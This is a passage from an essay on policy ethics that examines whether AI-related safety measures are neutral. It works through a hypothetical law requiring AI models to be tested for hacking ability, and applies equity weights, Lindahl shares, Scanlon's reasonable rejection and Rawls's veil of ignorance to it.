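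### Duties to fellow citizens

Defenders of the American government can accept much of this and reply that its job is to protect Americans. Wolfers did not doubt that a nation may protect what legitimately belongs to it, and thought this might even be a moral duty.

The usual argument for such a duty is based on relationships. Parents may feed their own children before feeding strangers, and governments have a special relationship with the people who pay their taxes, obey their laws and rely on them for defence. A more practical argument is that each government knows its own territory best, so most people will be better protected if every government concentrates on its own citizens. This argument is weaker for people whose governments cannot protect them, and it gives no reason to withhold help that a government could provide without protecting its own citizens any less.

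Suppose a government can secure one of two electricity grids for the same price. One serves 8 million of its citizens and the other serves 10 million foreigners. Neutral weighting favours the foreign grid. If the government gives its citizens' safety one and a half times the usual weight, the domestic grid counts as serving 12 million people, so the government secures that one. Few people would condemn it for this. But under the same weighting, it would have to choose the foreign grid if that grid served 13 million people. No amount of extra weight for citizens can justify refusing to share a fix with foreigners when sharing is free and puts no citizen at risk.

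A government's special duties also don't automatically stop at its citizens. A foreign employee in San Francisco pays American taxes, obeys American law and would suffer in an attack on the city's power supply. If those facts create the government's duty, she has much the same claim to protection as a citizen colleague. The government could reply that foreign governments may pressure their nationals to hand over secrets. But that is a claim about risk, which needs evidence about particular people or countries, and it doesn't show that the government owes her less.

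A duty to help one's own people also justifies less when helping them means harming others. Parents may pay for their child's piano lessons, but they may not injure another child to help their own win a competition. In the example of the software flaw, special duties could explain why A shares the fix with B before C, but they would not be enough to justify breaking into C's systems. A could justify that only as self-defence, with evidence that C threatened it. Wolfers described the view that national security justifies any sacrifice, especially one imposed on other nations, as one extreme, and he expected few people to hold it.

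Anthropic cannot easily use the argument from special duties to defend its choice of Glasswing members. A company has obligations to its customers and must obey the law, but it has no citizens. Anthropic's main defence is that protecting the most important software helps billions of people. Countries without members can accept this defence to the extent that the patches reach them.

For governments, the argument may be compatible with neutral justification. A Canadian can accept that the US government gives Americans some priority without thinking her life matters less, because the Canadian government may give her the same priority. The policy still departs from neutral weighting, but for a reason that people in every country could accept.

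Accepting this gives her a reason to let Washington favour Americans within limits, but no reason to think that she benefits or to help pay for the policy. If an official says that closing Fable to Canadians protected Americans, she can weigh that against what Canada lost. If he says that it protected everyone, the government's duty to Americans is no evidence for his claim, and he has to show how the closure helped her, perhaps by stopping criminals from attacking her local hospital.

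## How to test a safety measure for neutrality

Officials who say that a safety measure protects everyone can check the claim by listing the groups it affects and estimating what each would gain and lose. Those estimates cannot show whether the reasons for the measure are neutral, so officials also have to consider whether they would still accept those reasons if they belonged to another group or did not know which group they belonged to.

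Suppose a country has three regions, Coast, Plains and Hills, with a million people each. It is considering a law that would require AI developers to test each new model for its ability to break into bank and hospital software, and to warn the organisations at risk before releasing the model. A charge of $20 a person on phone bills would pay for the testing.

### The good, the baseline and the groups

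An analyst begins by specifying the good, which here is fewer successful attacks on banks and hospitals. "National security" is too vague, as Wolfers warned.

The analyst then needs a baseline of what would happen without the law, which may differ from what happens today. If the largest banks would soon pay for similar tests themselves, the analyst should credit the law only with the protection it adds. The University of Kentucky economist Blomquist argues in *Advice on Guidance* that rigorous estimates of who gains must include a credible baseline and allow for how people and markets behave.

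A useful list of groups separates people who are likely to gain or pay different amounts, and sets apart those who are already at a disadvantage. For AI measures, this often means grouping people by income, language, nationality, age or health. The list should include people who pay without benefiting, and people abroad if the measure affects them. In this example, the regions differ in income and in how well they can act on a warning.

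| Per person | Coast | Plains | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $72,000 | $44,000 | $20,000 |
| Benefit of the law | $80 | $30 | $5 |
| Cost | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Net result | +$60 | +$10 | −$15 |

The benefit is the most an average person in the region would pay for the extra protection. People in Coast bank online, and their hospitals have technicians who can fix a flaw within days. People in Hills have less money to spend on safety and mostly use cash, and their only hospital shares a technician with several others.

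### Adding up the gains and losses

The analyst can combine these figures in one formula:

total = Σ nᵢ × wᵢ × (bᵢ − cᵢ)

For each group *i*, *n* is the number of people, *w* is the weight on a dollar they gain or lose, *b* is the benefit per person and *c* is the cost per person. The symbol Σ means the sum over all groups.

If every dollar has a weight of 1, the total for one person from each region is $60 + $10 − $15 = $55. For the whole country it is $55 million, so the law passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. It fails a no-loser test because each person in Hills is $15 worse off.

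Now suppose the analyst uses equity weights of 1 for Coast, 2 for Plains and 6 for Hills, because a dollar matters more to poorer people. The total becomes 60 + 20 − 90 = −10, and the law fails. The weights have to apply to costs as well as benefits. An analyst who weighted only the benefits would get 80 + 60 + 30 − 60 = +110 and overlook how heavy a burden $20 is for someone in Hills.

The result depends a good deal on how people pay. The table shows different ways of dividing the same law's $60 cost among three people, one from each region. Because the law is a single yes-or-no choice, Lindahl shares here are proportional to each person's total benefit, so the charges are about $41.70, $15.70 and $2.60.

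| How people pay | Coast | Plains | Hills | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 each | +$60.0 | +$10.0 | −$15.0 | +55 | −10 |
| In proportion to income | +$48.2 | +$10.6 | −$3.8 | +55 | +46 |
| Lindahl shares | +$38.3 | +$14.3 | +$2.4 | +55 | +81 |

The unweighted total is the same in every row, so it cannot show whether a law hurts or helps the poorest region. Every group gains under Lindahl shares, but Coast still gains 16 times as much as Hills. Strictly neutral incidence would require each person to gain about $18.30. Each person would then pay $61.70 in Coast, pay $11.70 in Plains, and receive $13.30 in Hills.

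### Where equity weights come from

Governments usually derive equity weights from income. A group's weight can be

weight = (group's income ÷ median income)^−ε

where ε measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, put this formula in the November 2023 revision of Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations, and set ε at 1.4. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising policies, uses 1.3.

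The weights of 1, 2 and 6 come from the American figure, with Coast's income in place of the median in the formula. Using the median would roughly halve the weights and the total, but would not change the total's sign. With the British figure, the weights become 1, 1.9 and 5.3, and the total is about −0.3, so the law almost breaks even. With ε at 1, the total would be +22 and the law would pass. Two governments could therefore decide differently on the same law because of a small difference in a number that economists can estimate only roughly.

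Supporters of these weights think they make cost-benefit analysis more neutral. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a weighted dollar stands for the same amount of welfare whoever receives it, so everyone's welfare counts equally. The disagreement is over whether the analysis should be neutral between dollars, as an unweighted total is, or between units of welfare, as a weighted total aims to be. The $5 benefit in Hills counts as 30 after weighting, compared with 80 in Coast. Because the weights have removed the effect of low income, the remaining gap is a real difference in protection, caused by things like the shortage of technicians.

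Critics reply that weighting is a wasteful way to help the poor. At a median income of $75,000, the American formula gives a household on $25,000 a weight of about 4.7. An agency could then justify spending $100,000 of median taxpayers' money to protect that household's $25,000 house from floods. The family would probably prefer $50,000 in cash, which would also save taxpayers $50,000. This is close to Kaplow's argument for leaving redistribution to the tax system, and it has the same weakness, because governments seldom make such transfers.

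American agencies normally use one value for every life, whatever the person's income. If an agency valued each life at $10 million and then applied the 2023 weights, a life in a household on $25,000 would count as about $47 million and one in a household on $200,000 as about $2.5 million. The weights would correct for an effect of income that the common value had already removed. OMB exempted risks of death from the weights. Many international studies instead use people's own willingness to pay for safety, which still reflects their income, so there is a much better reason to apply weights in those studies.

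The American weights lasted little more than a year as official policy. Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that OMB kept its weighting recommendations in the final version after public comment. Every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis had opposed the proposed weights in a letter to OMB. Blomquist wanted agencies to base their main estimates on ordinary market values. In January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, OMB's director, Vought (2025), also revoked a companion guide that used the same weights and restored one from 1992.

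The change of policy did not settle the argument among economists. Cordes, one of the eight peer reviewers of the draft, still supports revising the old guidance, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) examines the practical problems with models and data that agencies face when they try to work out who gains from a rule.

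### How health economists choose weights

Health economists have a more detailed procedure, distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, which measures how a programme changes both total health and its distribution. Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, explain it using the English bowel cancer screening programme, which posts people a test to do at home.

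The screening study started from the health of the whole population, not only the people invited for screening, because the money spent on screening could have treated anyone. It then estimated how many people in each group would return the test. In areas with relatively few residents of South Asian origin, 66 per cent of men in the least deprived fifth of neighbourhoods returned it, compared with 42 per cent in the most deprived fifth. Screening improved average health, but although everyone received the same free kit, this difference in return rates slightly widened the health gap between rich and poor areas.

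Asaria and colleagues compared two ways of increasing participation. A simple reminder to everyone would cost £3.50 a person and raise participation by 6 percentage points. A more personal reminder, sent only to deprived areas and those with the most residents of South Asian origin, would cost £7 a person and raise it by 12 points. Among a million people, the universal reminder produced about 1,000 more QALYs, but the targeted one left health more equally distributed.

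To choose between them, an analyst needs to know how much average health people would give up for a more equal distribution. One common measure, based on the work of the economist Anthony Atkinson, converts an unequal distribution into the equal one that society would consider just as good:

equal equivalent = [average of h^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Here *h* is each person's expected lifetime health in QALYs, and ε is the strength of the aversion to inequality. Men in the most deprived areas could expect about 60.2 QALYs and men in the least deprived about 72.2. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 66.2. With ε at about 10.95, as estimated from a survey of the English public, the equal equivalent is about 63.6. Someone with that level of aversion would accept a fall of 2.6 QALYs in the average to remove the gap entirely, and would give a small gain for the less healthy group about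 seven times as much weight as the same gain for the healthier one.

The targeted reminder is the better choice when ε is above about 8, as it is in the survey. Analysts still rely on that survey, and a decade later *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways* used its value, rounded to 11. These weights serve a different purpose from those in Circular A-4, since a QALY already counts the same for rich and poor. A weight of seven deliberately prioritises people with worse health, so it departs from neutral weighting.

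The ranking also depends on who loses when screening takes money from other services. Asaria and colleagues first spread that loss equally. When they assumed that the least healthy group bore all of it, the targeted reminder never ranked first, and having no screening ranked best under a very strong aversion to inequality.

The same problem can undermine a weight that officials introduce out of compassion. In 2009 NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, began to accept about £50,000 per QALY for some drugs for people near the end of life, instead of its usual £20,000 to £30,000. This implied a weight of up to 2.5. But if £20,000 buys one QALY elsewhere, spending £50,000 on one dying patient's QALY takes 2.5 QALYs from other patients. If those patients are dying too, the policy harms the group it was meant to favour.

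### Varying each choice

After reaching a result, an analyst should change each assumption in turn. In the first changed row below, attacks would triple without the law, and the law would stop the same proportion of them.

| Assumption | Unweighted total | Weighted total | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | +55 | −10 | Hills, by $15 |
| Attacks would otherwise triple | +285 | +330 | Hills, by $5 |
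| An extra dollar loses value more slowly (ε of 1) | +55 | +22 | Hills, by $15 |
| Analyst treats Coast and Hills as one region | +55 | +104 | Apparently nobody |

The weighted result is sensitive to small errors in the estimated benefits. If the benefit in Hills were $6.70 instead of $5, the weighted total would be zero, and few surveys could measure such a small difference. The finding that Hills loses is much more robust, because the benefit there would have to be four times as large to cover the charge. The loss disappears from the result only when the analyst averages Hills with Coast, and Hills residents still bear it.

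Choosing the groups and weights before seeing the results helps, because researchers and agencies may prefer to publish flattering ones. In *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age*, Cookson, Griffin and colleagues (2021) discuss a review of 54 studies of fairness in health programmes, of which 78 per cent reported a favourable effect and only 6 per cent an unfavourable one. They think this may be a sign of publication bias. A government department that wants a safety law passed has a similar reason to publish the most favourable grouping.

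### Swapping places

The simplest way to test a measure's justification is to swap the groups' positions and see whether its supporters would still accept their own reason. Suppose the law's sponsors live in Coast and justify it by saying that the total benefit exceeds the total cost. They should support the same law, with the same flat charge, if Hills gained $80 a person and Coast gained $5. If they would demand a different charge, the total benefit was not their real reason.

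The test also applies to the American order of June 2026 that closed two Anthropic models to foreigners. An official might have defended it by arguing that a government may keep a dangerous tool from foreigners until it has checked the risk. The official would then have to accept a British order that shut Americans out of a British model for the same reason. A rule that gives priority to fellow citizens can pass the test, provided it allows other governments to do the same.

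Swapping places exposes favouritism towards a particular group, but can miss favouritism towards a characteristic. Coast's residents could consistently accept "We protect the most valuable property first" even if they became poor, but that rule would still send protection to the rich every time. An official can also describe a favoured group in general terms, such as "regions with a port and a stock exchange", when only one region has both. Past decisions are often better evidence than imagined ones. If the sponsors opposed a flat charge when Hills needed flood defences, they probably don't believe in flat charges now.

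### Reasonable rejection

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a more demanding standard in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. To apply this to a safety measure, an official identifies the person with the strongest complaint against it and compares that complaint with the strongest one against each alternative. Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time and does not add them up, so many small benefits cannot outweigh one serious burden just by being numerous.

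Under the flat charge, a person in Hills has the strongest complaint because they lose $15. If the only alternative were no law, a person in Coast could object to that alternative because they would miss out on a net gain of $60. With the weights from earlier, the loss in Hills counts as 90 and the missed gain in Coast as 60, so the person in Hills has the stronger complaint, though smaller weights might reverse this.

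The comparison is easier when there is a better way to pay for the law. Lindahl shares would cost each person in Coast $21.70 more than the flat charge but still leave them $38.30 better off than with no law. People in Coast would therefore have little ground for insisting on a flat charge that makes the poorest region worse off, and the person in Hills can reasonably reject that charge without rejecting the testing law.

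Complaints about danger can be much stronger than complaints about money. The programme of searches and arrests in the earlier example added far more to a minority's risk of death than it removed. A member of the minority could reasonably reject it, because nobody else would face a comparable danger if the programme were dropped.

This test measures the stricter version of neutral justification, but it doesn't give everyone a veto. A criminal who sells attack software would lose money under the law, but his complaint is not reasonable. The result depends heavily on the word "reasonably", and people who disagree about what is fair will often disagree about which complaints are reasonable. Refusing to add up different people's complaints can also produce harsh results. For example, one company's large loss could block a rule that would make ten million people slightly safer.

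### Choosing without knowing one's group

John Rawls suggested choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance". *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes people behind this veil as unaware of their social status, race, gender, assets, abilities, education and psychological dispositions. Since they cannot tell which principle would favour them, they have to choose one they could accept in any position.

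The economist John Harsanyi thought a rational person would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose whatever gave the highest average welfare, while Rawls thought people would protect themselves against the worst position. These views lead to different choices when people are charged for the law in proportion to their income. The weighted total is +46, so a person with an equal chance of living in any of the regions should expect to gain. But people in Hills, the poorest region, would lose $3.80 each, so someone who looked only at the worst position would prefer no law. Under either view, people would reject the flat charge and accept Lindahl shares.

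Rawls designed his principles for a society's main institutions, so applying his reasoning to one safety measure extends it beyond its original purpose. Philosophers also disagree about which institutions count. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, which applies his theory to AI, notes that some include only institutions with legal power to coerce and leave out private companies.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested how people choose in practice. They recruited 2,508 people for five online experiments and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees for a small bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the experiments participants believed the others were human.

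Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could help the players who started worst off, or collect as many trees as possible by helping players in the dense fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others found out only afterwards.

| Experiment | People recruited | Odds of choosing to help the worst off, behind the veil compared with knowing one's field |
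|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 239 | 9.3 times as high |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 times as high |
| Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 times as high |
| Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 times as high |
| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant difference |

The two larger experiments give the more reliable estimates. The result for the basic version is very imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). The last experiment suggests that the veil may have little effect unless somebody states the principles.

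Weidinger and colleagues then moved participants to a random field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the larger repeat, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to gain from switching. Of these, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their original choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. A principle is a better basis for policy if people still support it when their position changes and they would gain by dropping it.

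Most people behind the veil chose as Rawls predicted, but apparently not for the reasons he gave. Rawls imagined people who take no interest in one another and want to secure their own position. In the basic version, whether participants mentioned fairness explained about 51 per cent of the variation in their choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk explained 6.5 per cent. This is better evidence that the veil makes people think about fairness than that rational self-interest leads to Rawls's principle.

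The experiments also differ from real decisions about AI safety policy. All participants lived in Britain, the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, and nobody had to pay for the assistant. Participants could choose between only two principles, although some earlier experiments found support for a mixture that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes the total. Weidinger and colleagues call for tests of such mixtures and studies in other cultures, and they accept that experiments cannot settle which principle is right.

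Philosophers have long complained that the veil hides too much. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5* agrees that the veil alone leads people to ignore the real world, but defends it as a way to correct for personal bias. For safety policy, the veil should hide only which group a person belongs to, not facts about the groups. Someone who didn't know that the hospital in Hills shared its technician wouldn't understand why a warning helped so little there. *COVID-19 double jeopardy* takes a similar approach to scarce medical care in a pandemic, combining the veil with full attention to existing inequalities.

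The tests use different senses of neutrality, so a safety measure can pass some and fail others. The table applies them to the three ways of paying for the law, using the weights of 1, 2 and 6, and compares each way with having no law.

| Test | Sense of neutrality | $20 each | By income | Lindahl shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive unweighted total | Weighting, with the dollar as the unit | Pass | Pass | Pass |
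| Positive weighted total | Weighting, with welfare as the unit | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No group loses | Incidence, minimum version | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Groups gain similar amounts | Incidence, full version | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Swapped places | Justification | Depends on the reason | Depends on the reason | Depends on the reason |
| Reasonable rejection | Justification, stricter version | Fail | Probably fail | Probably pass |
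| Veil, highest average welfare | Justification | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Veil, best worst position | Justification | Fail | Fail | Pass |

### Is any baseline or grouping neutral?

A critic could accept this arithmetic but object that it obscures the choice of baseline and groups, which can favour one side before the calculation starts.

There is good evidence that the label on a group can change the weight people give to it. McNamara, Tsuchiya and Holmes (2021), in *Does the UK-public's aversion to inequalities in health differ by group-labelling*, asked 80 people in Sheffield and Hull to choose between two health programmes, one benefiting people with a shorter life expectancy and the other benefiting people with a longer one. Half read that these groups were the poorest and richest fifths of society, and the rest read that they were people with Disease A and Disease B. Participants were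 more averse to the inequality when it was between rich and poor, partly because they cared about differences in money as well as health.

Researchers haven't agreed on which groups to use either. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological heterogeneity and equity challenges of distributional cost-effectiveness analysis in healthcare*, reviewed 28 studies and found no standard criteria. About 46 per cent relied mainly on social and structural characteristics, and 32 per cent on race and ethnicity.

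The critic is right that no grouping is neutral in itself, but some are more informative than others. An analyst can calculate an average from separate figures for Coast and Hills, but cannot recover those figures from the average. This is a good reason to start with the smaller groups and require anyone who wants to combine them to explain why. The division has to stop somewhere, because almost any law harms some individual. Separating groups is most useful where the differences between them are large and lasting, and result from something people cannot easily change, such as their first language.

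Choosing a baseline is harder, because baselines can contain old injustices. Suppose Hills is poor because an earlier government flooded its farmland to generate electricity for Coast. An analyst who starts from today's incomes treats the result of that decision as normal. The analyst can add a second baseline in which Hills had received compensation, but no calculation can determine how much it should have received. A claim of neutrality therefore has to state its baseline. People can check the claim "This law is neutral compared with today's distribution," and people in Hills can accept it while still demanding compensation for their farmland.

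### Should safety policy favour the worst off?

A different objection is that neutrality is the wrong aim, because fairness may require favouring the people who have least. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes Rawls's second principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", among other conditions. By that standard, a law that gave every region the same net benefit might still do too little for Hills.

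This is a strong objection to treating neutrality as the whole of fairness, but a weaker one to the tests, because someone who wants to favour the worst off still has to know who they are and how much they gain. The estimates also help in choosing a remedy. Rejecting the law would save each person in Hills $15, but would cost each person in Coast $60 and each person in Plains $10. Keeping the law and charging Lindahl shares would leave each person in Hills $2.40 better off than without it.

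Cases are harder when nobody can change who pays, as often happens between countries. If the flat charge were the only option and a dollar in Plains had a weight of 2, the law would break even when a dollar in Hills had a weight of about 5.3. Anyone who would give a dollar in Hills more weight than that should oppose the law, and anyone who would give it less should support it, so any remaining disagreement is about that weight.

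Absolute priority for the worst off would be hard to defend here, because it would require rejecting the law even if each person in Hills lost one cent and everyone else gained a thousand dollars. Equity weights allow a large enough gain elsewhere to outweigh a small loss to the poorest, which seems closer to what most people believe.

Income may also be the wrong way to identify the worst off. A healthy farmer in Hills earns less than a patient in Coast who depends on a ventilator, but the patient could die if attackers shut down the hospital. Judged by health, the law protects one of the worst-off people in the country, and the farmer helps pay for it. An official who wants to put the worst off first has to decide which of these two people is worse off before choosing any weights.
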